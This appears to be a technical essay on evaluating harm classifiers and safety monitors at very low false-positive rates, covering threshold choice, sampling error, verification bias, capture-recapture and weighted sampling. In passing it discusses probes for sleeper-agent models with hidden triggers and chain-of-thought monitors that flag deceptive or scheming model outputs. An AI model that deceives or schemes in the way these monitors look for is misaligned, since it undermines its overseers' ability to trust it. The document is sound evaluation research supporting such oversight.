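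Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. FPRs below 0.1% occupy a thousandth of the width of an ordinary axis, but two fifths of a log axis from 0.001% to 100%. More recently, *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) also compares attacks by their recall at 0.1% FPR.

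AI safety researchers have the same difficulty with AUROC. Anthropic published probes for detecting "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when their input contains a trigger, and all the probes had AUROCs of around 97% to 99%. To make the differences visible, Anthropic enlarged the part of the ROC curve below 5% FPR. Readers could estimate recall at 1% FPR from the enlarged plot, but not at 0.1%. Log axes and a table of recall at fixed low FPRs would let later researchers compare their probes with these.

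Harm classifiers need a low FPR for a different reason, which is that harmless exchanges are so numerous. They also need good recall, because a classifier that catches only one harmful exchange in a thousand is nearly useless, whereas an attack that exposes one person in a thousand is a success for the attacker.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) shows how much the choice of FPR can matter. It compares a safety classifier before and after fine-tuning, using 105 harmful requests:

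| FPR | Recall before fine-tuning | Recall after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 47% |
| 1% | 24% | 89% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |

At 10% FPR, the original classifier looks mediocre but usable. At 0.1% it catches nothing.

### Should a classifier reason before it answers?

Many language models do better on difficult questions if they write out their reasoning first. *Reasoning's Razor*, a 2025 study from Apple by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, tested whether this also helps classifiers on two tasks. For safety detection, the classifier decided whether a user's prompt or a model's response was unsafe, using nine benchmarks that included ToxicChat and HarmBench. For hallucination detection, it decided whether the documents supplied with a question supported the answer, using six benchmarks.

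The researchers tested eight models on both tasks without further training. Five were general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). They also tested three fine-tuned classifiers. One was a Llama model they trained for safety detection on about 128,000 examples with written-out reasoning. The other two were existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

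Each classifier answered once directly and once after reasoning. Its score was the probability it gave to the word "Unsafe" rather than "Safe", or to "FAIL" rather than "PASS", when it came to answer. To calculate accuracy, the researchers used a threshold of 0.5. They then raised the threshold until the FPR was at most 1%, 3% or 5%. These are the averages for two of the fine-tuned classifiers:

| | Safety, with reasoning | Safety, without | Lynx-8B, with reasoning | Lynx-8B, without |
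| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

A team that chose the safety classifier's mode by accuracy would turn reasoning on. If the benchmark rates held in the running example, an operator who accepted 10,000 false alarms would catch 14 of the 100 harmful exchanges with reasoning and 40 without. At 0.1% FPR, the classifier would catch about 4 with reasoning and 20 without.

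In all 19 combinations of model and task, average recall at 1% FPR was lower with reasoning than with direct answers, although accuracy was higher with reasoning in 16. AUROC did not always agree with recall at 1% FPR. Both favoured direct answers for the fine-tuned safety classifier, but AUROC favoured reasoning for seven of the ten hallucination detectors. One of the seven, Lynx-70B, is doubtful because most of its figures for one benchmark are identical to Lynx-8B's, which looks like a copying error. For Lynx-8B, direct answers are better at 1% FPR and reasoning is slightly better at 5%, so the right choice depends on the operating point.

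Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to reasoning's effect on the scores. With reasoning, most of the safety classifier's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when it was wrong. Without reasoning, more of the scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and the errors were less confident. The researchers also stopped models partway through reasoning to see how the score changed. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%.

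Extreme scores cannot fully explain the loss of recall at 1% FPR. If reasoning pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the cases in the same order, the evaluator could move the threshold to match and recall would not change. The loss must come from harmless cases scoring as high as or higher than harmful ones at the top of the ranking. The averages of how scores developed are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they include only harmless cases that the model ended up flagging, where a rise is most likely. Reasoning can remove many false alarms at the default threshold. In one comparison with a Llama model, it corrected 705 of 1,095 false alarms and introduced only 63 new ones. But the model can be very confident in the false alarms that remain, and these are the ones that matter at a strict threshold.

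The researchers' main remedy is to run the classifier both ways and average the two scores. Covid questions were one of the exceptions where reasoning helped QwQ-32B. Its recall at 1% FPR was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. They say averaging consistently matches or beats the better mode. Their safety results are more mixed. Among the five general models, averaging beat the better mode slightly for three and did worse for two. The operator still has to pay for the reasoning. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was highly certain helped too, but direct answers remained better overall.

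Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked badly. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, it cut average recall at 1% FPR from 30.6% to 10.0%, and recall was zero on five of the nine safety benchmarks. The stated numbers ranked cases much as the word probabilities did, but they had too few distinct values to set a precise threshold. For instance, if a model gives its highest confidence to 3% of harmless cases, the only way to get below 3% FPR is to flag nothing.

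### Sampling error at low FPRs

A strict FPR limit requires a large set of harmless test cases. With 1,000 of them, a threshold for 0.1% FPR depends only on the highest-scoring case, and the classifier flags everything that scores at least as high. The threshold's true FPR will exceed 0.2% if all 1,000 cases fall outside the top 0.2% of harmless traffic, which has a probability of 0.998^1000, or about 13.5%. By the same reasoning, the true FPR will be between 0.0025% and 0.37% in 95% of such tests.

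This uncertainty also affects recall. For a classifier with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99, recall is 22% at the lower of those FPRs and 73% at the higher. An evaluator could label thousands of harmful cases and still not know the recall at 0.1% FPR, because the threshold for that FPR is uncertain.

With 10,000 harmless cases and ten false alarms, the 95% interval for the FPR is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing it to within about 20% of the estimate takes around 100 false alarms, so the evaluator needs 100,000 harmless cases for an FPR of 0.1% and a million for 0.01%. Ordinary traffic can supply this many presumed negatives with little effort, as long as the FPR is well above the prevalence.

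Published tests can be far smaller than this. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) reports a "remarkably low" FPR of 1.04% for a monitor that looks for errors in a model's reasoning. The test had 193 error-free cases, so this rate corresponds to two false alarms, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 3.7%. A competing method raised seven false alarms. If the two methods had the same true FPR and their errors were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

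Evaluators should also choose the threshold on one sample and measure FPR on another, since a threshold fitted to the random quirks of one sample will look better there than elsewhere. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses a separate calibration set to pick a threshold that controls the false alarm rate. It counts false alarms per conversation or chain of reasoning, which is stricter than counting per message. If a monitor checks 20 messages in each conversation with an FPR of 0.1% per message, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 2% of harmless conversations.

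### Thresholds on different traffic

The FPR can change when the mix of harmless exchanges changes, but a lower prevalence of harm does not affect it. Suppose chemistry questions make up 1% of a chatbot's harmless traffic and the classifier flags 5% of them, compared with 0.05% of everything else. The overall FPR is 0.1%. At a chemical company where 40% of the staff's questions are about chemistry, the same classifier and threshold would have an FPR of 2%. Anthropic saw a similar shift when it applied thresholds set on public ChatGPT conversations to Claude's traffic.

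The mix of negatives used to set thresholds also affects comparisons between classifiers. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, two fine-tuned versions of a classifier had similar recall at most of the FPRs tested. But at the same thresholds, one version wrongly flagged about half as many requests from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that test for excessive caution. Setting the thresholds on XSTest would have given that version a lower threshold and possibly a clear lead in recall.

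The operator can correct for much of this after launch by adjusting the threshold on live traffic. This requires no expert labels, because the flag rate approximates the FPR. The evaluator then has to measure recall again at the new threshold.

### The cost of each error

A limit of 0.1% or 1% is usually a round number. To choose the limit properly, the operator has to compare the harm done by a miss with the harm done by a false alarm. The expected cost per exchange is:

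expected cost = prevalence × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold slightly increases both recall and FPR. It is worth doing as long as prevalence × cost of a miss × the gain in recall exceeds (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm × the rise in FPR. The best threshold is where the two are equal. The gain in recall divided by the rise in FPR is the slope of the ROC curve, so at the best threshold:

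slope = ((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the first factor is 9,999, so the slope at the best operating point is 1 only if a miss is as bad as 9,999 false alarms. Evaluators who pick the threshold that maximises recall minus FPR, a common default, implicitly make this assumption, because the slope is 1 at that threshold.

Here are the best operating points in the running example for a classifier with normal scores and an AUROC of 0.99:

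| False alarms as costly as one miss | Slope | FPR | False alarms | Harmful exchanges caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 909 | 0.01% | 100 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.12% | 1,160 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.95% | 9,500 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 50,000 | 95 |

If a miss is really as bad as 100 false alarms, the operating point in the last row is as bad as about 50,500 false alarms, including the five misses. Flagging nothing would be equivalent to 10,000 false alarms, and the best threshold is equivalent to about 5,200.

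In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) objects to metrics whose best threshold moves as events become rarer. In his simulations, the threshold that maximises F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as prevalence fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. He proposes metrics that avoid this. The main one is recall / (α × FPR + 1 − α), which does not include prevalence. The value of α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much the institution wants to avoid false alarms.

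If the weights given to a miss and a false alarm are fixed, however, the threshold should rise as harm becomes rarer, because each harmful exchange caught comes with more false alarms. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this but assumes that a miss becomes proportionally worse as events become rarer. That may suit a bank regulator, who would be alarmed by a default in a supposedly safe portfolio. But it is hard to see why one set of weapon instructions would do twice as much damage if there were half as many others.

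At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, his settings also imply that a miss is at least as bad as about 10,000 false alarms. His simulations use α values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. At the maximum of his metric, the slope of the ROC curve is α × recall / (α × FPR + 1 − α), which cannot exceed 1 if α is 0.5 or less. In the simulations, AUROC also rises from 0.88 to nearly 1 as events become rarer. Rarity alone should not raise AUROC, so the simulated scores probably changed in some other way.

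### Net benefit and review capacity

Net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical prediction models, expresses the same trade-off in a more readable unit. It counts the harmful cases caught and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them at the chosen exchange rate:

net benefit = recall × prevalence − FPR × (1 − prevalence) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

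Suppose one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and two classifiers both have 90% recall but have FPRs of 0.1% and 0.9%. In the running example, the classifier with the lower FPR catches 90 harmful exchanges and raises 1,000 false alarms, so its net benefit is 90 − 1,000/100 = 80 per million exchanges, the same as a classifier that catches 80 and raises no false alarms. The other classifier raises about 9,000 false alarms, so its net benefit is 90 − 9,000/100 = 0, the same as flagging nothing. If a miss were only as bad as 11 false alarms, even the better classifier would have a slightly negative net benefit.

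Operators seldom know the exact ratio, so Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over a range of plausible ones. A classifier with the higher net benefit over the whole range is the better choice even if nobody can agree on a single ratio. The calculation still needs an estimate of prevalence. If only 50 exchanges per million were harmful, the better classifier's net benefit at a ratio of 100 would fall from 80 to 35.

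A review team may find it easier to say how many cases it can read. The evaluator can then flag the highest-scoring exchanges up to that limit and report recall. With time for 500 cases per million exchanges, the team would find 50 of the 100 harmful ones with the split classifier and about one with the smooth classifier. Setting the threshold takes no labels, since the operator only counts flags, and the workload stays the same when the traffic changes. But a fixed capacity limits recall when harmful exchanges surge. If they rose to 2,000 per million, the team could catch at most a quarter of them, however good the classifier was. Capacity is also the wrong basis for a classifier that blocks replies automatically, because its false alarms affect users rather than reviewers.

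### What system cards report

AI companies' system cards seldom give enough figures to work out how a monitor performs on live traffic. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a monitor for biological and chemical threats with its o3 and o4-mini models. According to the technology site Nerds Chalk, the monitor blocked 98.7% of risky requests in tests. A monitor that blocked every request would score 100%, so a block rate can't be interpreted without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

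OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that a monitor that checks the model's chain of thought for signs of deception had 81% precision and 84% recall on an internal dataset. On conversations representative of real use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. The card gives no FPR with these figures, and precision depends on how much of the dataset was deceptive.

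If 2% of the dataset was deceptive, the stated precision and recall imply an FPR of 0.4%, and about 2% of gpt-5-thinking's responses were deceptive. If 10% was deceptive, the implied FPR is 2.2%, and false positives alone could account for every flag on gpt-5-thinking. The comparison between the models is more reliable than either rate. If the monitor has the same FPR on both, false positives add nearly the same amount to each flag rate, so deception fell by at least as large a proportion as the flags did. The FPR could differ, though, if the two models write out their reasoning differently.

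OpenAI's later work on how well monitors can read a model's reasoning uses g-mean², the product of recall and the true negative rate (one minus the FPR). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also plots the two rates separately, which matters because the product is insensitive to FPR when harm is rare. A monitor with 90% recall and 0.1% FPR and one with 90.8% recall and 1% FPR both score 0.899. In the running example, the second monitor would catch about one more harmful exchange and raise about 9,000 more false alarms.

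OpenAI warns that GPT-5.4's recall is based on relatively few positive cases. It also found that some of the monitor's apparent errors came from mismatched labels. On a test for scheming, the monitor flagged generally suspicious behaviour, while the grader counted only the specific misconduct being tested. OpenAI plans to omit that test, and another with a similar problem, from future system cards until it has improved them.

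The same card estimates how often the model would break OpenAI's policies in ordinary use. OpenAI took conversations representative of recent traffic, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each and labelled the replies automatically. It estimates that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million replies. A labeller with an FPR of 0.05% would wrongly flag about 500 per million even if the model never broke the policy. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for large increases between models, and a small, steady FPR matters less for that purpose.

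## Bias from labelling only some outputs

Once a classifier is in use, experts mostly label the exchanges it flags. User reports add a few cases, but hardly anyone reads the rest of the traffic. An evaluator can estimate precision from these labels but not recall, and comparisons based on them favour the classifier that is already running.

Suppose this classifier, the incumbent, flags 500 exchanges in the running example, and reviewers find that 50 are harmful. Its precision is 10%. Its recall also depends on how many harmful exchanges it did not flag. The 999,500 unflagged exchanges include another 50 harmful ones, but users report only five of them. The evaluator therefore knows of 55 harmful exchanges, 50 of which the incumbent flagged, so its recall appears to be 91% when it is actually 50%.

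The apparent recall of 91% is an upper limit, because finding more misses can only lower it. It also rises when people report fewer misses. If the company hid its reporting form and received one report instead of five, apparent recall would be 98%.

### Why the incumbent looks better than a challenger

Suppose a challenger flags 500 exchanges and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones, including 40 of the 50 that the incumbent caught. The only positives the evaluator knows about are the incumbent's 50.

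| | Incumbent | Challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True recall | 50% | 80% |
| Recall on the incumbent's catches | 100% | 80% |
| True precision | 10% | 16% |
| Precision if unlabelled flags count as harmless | 10% | 8% |

The challenger is better than the incumbent on both measures but looks worse on both. Its 40 new catches count as false alarms because nobody has labelled them. Its measured recall happens to be correct, because it catches the same share of all harm as of the harm the incumbent caught. The incumbent's recall of 100% is misleading, because any classifier would score 100% on its own catches. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the evaluation data come from the decision system people want to improve.

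Experts can make the comparison fair by also labelling the challenger's flags, which takes at most 500 more labels. They would find 80 harmful exchanges among the challenger's flags, compared with 50 among the incumbent's, so the challenger's recall is 1.6 times as high. This ratio is correct however much harm both classifiers missed, because both recalls are divided by the same total number of harmful exchanges. But that total is unknown, so the recalls could be 80% and 50% or 8% and 5%.

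### Verification bias and the Begg-Greenes correction

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. They usually send only patients with abnormal results for a definitive test such as a biopsy, so they seldom learn which of the other patients were ill. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

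Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan is abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 50/55, or 91%, the same as the incumbent's apparent recall.

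The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales up each group. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably have it. One eighth of the biopsies after normal scans found cancer, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. In the terms used for classifiers:

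corrected recall = F × h(F) / (F × h(F) + U × h(U))

F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged exchanges, and h(F) and h(U) are the shares of labelled exchanges in each group that are harmful. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, the correction lowered estimated sensitivity from 97% to 86%.

The formula assumes that the labelled exchanges in each group are representative of the unlabelled ones. The safest way to ensure this for the unflagged group is to label a random sample of it. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) gives the same advice, but its data come from a prostate cancer trial that did not follow it. Of the 221 men who had negative results on all three screening tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because a computer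 program had detected a lesion on his scan. The Begg-Greenes method estimated the rate of significant cancer among the other 220 from his result alone, so the estimate could only be 0% or 100%.

Even with a random sample, the correction is unstable when there are few known misses. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsies after normal scans found cancer, 87% if one did, and 100% if none did.

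The instability is much worse when harm is rare. Suppose the incumbent's true recall is 50%, and experts label all 500 of its flags and 10,000 random unflagged exchanges. They have a 61% chance of finding no harm in the random sample, which gives a corrected recall of 100%. They have a 30% chance of finding one harmful exchange, which gives 33%. Finding two or more gives 20% or lower, so no possible result is close to the true recall.

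More labels help only if enough of them go to low-scoring cases. Cronin and Vickers simulated a study of 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, with a test whose true AUROC was 0.75. In one version, 60% of participants had the definitive test, but almost none of the lowest-scoring 40% did. The corrected AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 in 95% of runs. When doctors chose only 10% of participants for the definitive test but spread their choices more evenly across the scores, the range was 0.68 to 0.82.

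### Labels missing for reasons tied to the harm

If reviewers choose which exchanges to label by score alone, the labels are "missing at random" given the score. This means that among exchanges with the same score, the unlabelled ones are as likely to be harmful as the labelled ones. People often report a reply because it was harmful, so labels that come from user reports are "missing not at random".

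The Begg-Greenes correction gives absurd results when the labels come from user reports. The incumbent's only labelled unflagged exchanges are the five that users reported, and all five are harmful. The formula would therefore count all 999,500 unflagged exchanges as harmful and give a recall of 0.005%. Even if users had also reported 495 harmless unflagged exchanges, it would estimate about 10,000 misses and a recall of 0.5%. User reports are good for finding failures, but evaluators should leave them out of this calculation.

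Courts and lenders have a related problem because human decisions determine which outcomes they observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A defendant can fail to return to court only if a judge has released them, so nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Judges may also notice things that the records leave out, so a released defendant may be a lower risk than a jailed one with the same records.

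Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose two judges see similar defendants, and one releases 90 out of 100 while the other releases 80. The algorithm picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail instead. The evaluator then compares how the remaining 80 behaved with how the strict judge's 80 behaved, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

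The comparison needs judges with similar caseloads, so Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used data from courts that assign cases to judges almost at random. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people.

An operator could create similar variation by lowering the flagging threshold on a random tenth of traffic. Reviewers would then find some of the harm that the usual threshold misses, but none that scores below the lower threshold. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections need every case to have some chance of getting a label, which is rarely true when people or programs choose the cases.

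Lenders observe repayment only from the applicants they accept. According to *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), inferring outcomes for rejected applicants has only modest potential to improve a credit-scoring model. Correcting the evaluation is more promising. The results suggest that a lender using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

Hidden reasons for testing can reverse what a score means. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models predicted which of these patients would have a stent or bypass, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the same models did worse than chance at predicting major cardiac events within 30 days,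 with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478.

Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors seldom order the invasive test for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of high risk. The two sets of AUROCs are for different outcomes, and a cardiac event only roughly indicates a missed diagnosis, but the explanation fits another of the study's results. Models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on an ECG still had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310.

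The same reversal can happen with harm labels. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 exchanges about weapons and find 50 harmful ones. They also read 100 ordinary-looking exchanges because of user complaints, and find the other 50. Among the labelled exchanges, 5% of those about weapons are harmful, compared with 50% of the ordinary-looking ones. A detector that only scores weapons talk higher would have an AUROC of 0.275 on the labelled exchanges but 0.75 on all traffic. The labels are all correct and include every harmful exchange, but the labelled harmless exchanges are mostly about weapons, unlike traffic as a whole. Adding a random sample of traffic as presumed negatives would fix the problem here.

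### Filling in missing labels

An evaluator can estimate each unlabelled exchange's probability of being harmful instead of scaling up whole groups. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) first convert the classifier's scores into calibrated probabilities, so that about 20% of the cases with a probability of 20% are positive. They then draw a random label for each unlabelled case according to its probability, calculate the metric and repeat. The distribution of results shows how much uncertainty the missing labels add to the metric.

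They tested this on six public datasets, including bank marketing and personal income data, after hiding 10%, 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% hidden at random, the average error in recall was about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.5 points when the unlabelled cases were ignored. The average error in AUROC was 0.010, compared with 0.098 when they were ignored. The AUROC comparison is suspicious, because dropping cases at random should leave AUROC about the same on average.

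Dervovic and Cashmore also hid positives and negatives at different rates, so whether a label was missing depended on its true value. All the methods became less accurate. Filling in labels still beat ignoring the missing cases on most metrics but did worse on recall, because the calibrated probabilities no longer matched the hidden cases.

Harm classifiers would be a much harder test of the method. Their operators lack labels for more than 99.9% of traffic rather than 30%, and unlike Dervovic and Cashmore, they have no fully labelled sample for calibration. Small calibration errors can then change the estimated recall a lot. If the true average probability of harm among the incumbent's unflagged exchanges is 1 in 20,000 and the method uses that figure, it infers 50 misses and a recall of 50%. If it used 1 in 10,000 instead, it would infer a recall of 33%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would infer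 83%. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that the method tolerates errors in individual probabilities if they average out, but here the average is in doubt. The method's own distribution for recall would not reveal an error in the average, because at 1 in 20,000 it would run from about 44% to 58% whether or not that figure was right.

### Estimating missed harm from overlap

Capture-recapture, a method developed for counting animals, can use two classifiers to estimate the harm that both missed. Biologists catch some fish, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version with two inspectors looking for the same defects.

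For the two harm classifiers, experts label everything that either one flags. The challenger catches 40 of the incumbent's 50. If the classifiers' errors are independent, it should also catch 80% of all harm, so its 80 catches imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (incumbent's catches × challenger's catches) / catches in common = 50 × 80 / 40 = 100

Now suppose the classifiers tend to miss the same exchanges and have 48 catches in common:

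| | 40 in common | 48 in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated total | 100 | 83 |
| Estimated recall of the incumbent | 50% | 60% |
| Estimated recall of the challenger | 80% | 96% |
| Estimated number missed by both | 10 | 1 |
| True number missed by both | 10 | 18 |

If the two classifiers had 48 catches in common, the evaluator would conclude that together they had found almost everything, when they had missed 18 of the 100. Classifiers that specialise in different harms make the estimate too high. With only 32 catches in common, the estimated total would be 125.

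*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which deals with deaths in the Gaza war, lists independence as one of four conditions for the simple estimate. The other three are that the population stays the same between samples, the records are matched correctly, and every member is equally easy to catch. An evaluator can meet the population and matching conditions by running both classifiers on the same traffic. But some harmful exchanges are easier to catch than others, and this alone can produce the overlap of 48.

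Suppose that 50 of the harmful exchanges are blatant and 50 are subtle. The incumbent catches 45 blatant and five subtle exchanges, while the challenger catches all 50 blatant and 30 subtle ones. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, the two classifiers will share 45 blatant catches and about three subtle ones, or about 48 in total. Estimating each kind separately solves the problem, since 45 × 50 / 45 and 5 × 30 / 3 are both 50. But the estimate for subtle harm depends on just three shared catches, and would be 75 with two or about 38 with four.

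### Why classifiers miss the same harm

Developers often build classifiers from similar language models and train them on the same public collections of attacks. A challenger trained on the incumbent's flags may also learn to miss the attacks that the incumbent misses.

Large language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after adjusting for which company made them. Shared training may not explain all of the agreement, since some questions probably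 have one especially plausible wrong answer, but the cause makes no difference for capture-recapture.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These correlations exaggerate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

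The most direct evidence comes from *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test of classifiers that screen text for harm. On its Instagram rules, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. An average that low means most of the classifiers were weak on the same kind of harm, so their overlap would be a poor guide to how much of it they had all missed. Evaluators should treat the capture-recapture total as a minimum and the resulting recall as a maximum, unless they have reason to think that the two classifiers specialise in different harms.

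Detectors that work in different ways are less likely to make the same errors. User reports could serve as one such detector if the classifier logs its flags without blocking replies, since users cannot report replies they never see. If users report ten harmful exchanges and the classifier had flagged five of them, its estimated recall is 50%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 81%. This estimate will be too high if the harm users notice is also the easiest to flag.

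A random sample is selected independently of any classifier. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) uses one as the second source to count breast cancer recurrences. The random sample alone gave an estimate of about 160 recurrences (95% interval 113 to 206). Combining it with error-prone diagnostic records gave a similar but more precise estimate. For rarer harms, a plain random sample contains too few cases, so evaluators need to sample more heavily where harm is likely and weight the results to correct for this.

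## Spending a small label budget by weighted sampling

Suppose an evaluator has a budget for 2,000 expert labels in the running example of a million exchanges. A random sample of that size has an 82% chance of containing no harmful exchanges. Weighted sampling makes it possible to estimate precision with far fewer labels, but recall still depends on how many harmful exchanges received low scores.

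### Dividing by the chance of selection

The evaluator gives every exchange a known chance of entering the sample and sets that chance higher for exchanges that look harmful. Each harmful exchange in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. If the chance was one in ten, the exchange counts as ten, because on average nine others like it stayed out of the sample. In symbols:

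estimated total harm = sum of y / π over the labelled exchanges

Here y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and π is the exchange's chance of selection. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It is unbiased because a harmful exchange adds 1/π with probability π and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1. The related Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for samples that can repeat an exchange. It averages y/p over all draws, where p is the chance of picking that exchange on a single draw.

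Suppose a classifier gives high scores to 100 of 1,000 exchanges, and 20 of those 100 are harmful. Of the 900 with low scores, 10 are harmful. The evaluator labels half of the high-scoring exchanges and a tenth of the low-scoring ones, and finds ten harmful exchanges in the first group and one in the second. The weighted estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 30 harmful exchanges, which is correct. Without the weights, the estimated prevalence would be 11/140, or 7.9%, instead of 3%. But the single low-scoring case accounts for a third of the weighted estimate, which would have been 20 if the evaluator had found no such cases and 40 if there had been two in the sample.

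To estimate recall, the evaluator divides the weighted count of flagged harm by the weighted count of all harm. The ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually slightly biased, but the bias shrinks toward zero as the number of labels grows.

### Why recall depends on the low scores

Suppose a classifier flags the top-scoring 1% of exchanges in the running example. These 10,000 exchanges include 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and the other 990,000 include five. True recall is therefore 95%, and precision is just under 1%. The evaluator labels 1,000 random exchanges from each group.

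The flagged sample should contain nine or ten harmful exchanges. If it contains ten, the estimate is 100 harmful exchanges among the flags, with a 95% interval of about 48 to 183, which corresponds to a precision of 0.5% to 1.8%. Finding ten harmful exchanges by random sampling would take about 100,000 labels.

The unflagged sample will contain no harmful exchanges 99.5% of the time, and estimated recall will then be 100%. Otherwise it will almost certainly contain exactly one, which will count as 990 harmful exchanges and lower estimated recall to about 9%. The estimate of missed harm is right on average, since 0.5% of 990 is about five, but it is as unstable as the Begg-Greenes correction.

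If the evaluator labels 1,000 unflagged exchanges and finds none harmful, there could still be up to about 2,970 missed cases by the rule of three. With that many misses, the classifier would have caught 95 of 3,065 harmful exchanges, so on these labels alone its recall could be as low as 3%. To show that recall is at least 50%, the evaluator would need to label about 31,000 unflagged exchanges and find none harmful. Showing that it is at least 90% would take about 240,000, and a sample that large would probably include one of the five real misses, which would raise the requirement further.

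Weighted sampling therefore lets evaluators estimate precision and the amount of flagged harm with few labels, but the recall estimate depends almost entirely on the low-scoring group. Pooling the two samples can hide this dependence. All ten harmful exchanges in the labelled data were flagged, so the textbook formula for a proportion gives a recall of 100% with no margin of error. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calls this the naive binomial interval and points out that it generally fails when evaluators sample flagged and unflagged cases at different rates. Some of the alternatives he examines simulate plausible amounts of harm in each group separately.

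### Dividing labels between groups

For a fixed budget, the estimate of total harm is most precise if each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group that is harmful. In the example, this rule, called Neyman allocation, assigns 30% of the labels to flagged exchanges and 70% to unflagged ones, because the unflagged group is so large.

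The best split for estimating recall is more extreme, with 2% of the labels going to flagged exchanges and 98% to unflagged ones. One more missed exchange would lower recall by almost a percentage point, while one more caught exchange would raise it by only 0.05 points. Even with this split, 2,000 labels would have only a 1% chance of including any of the five misses.

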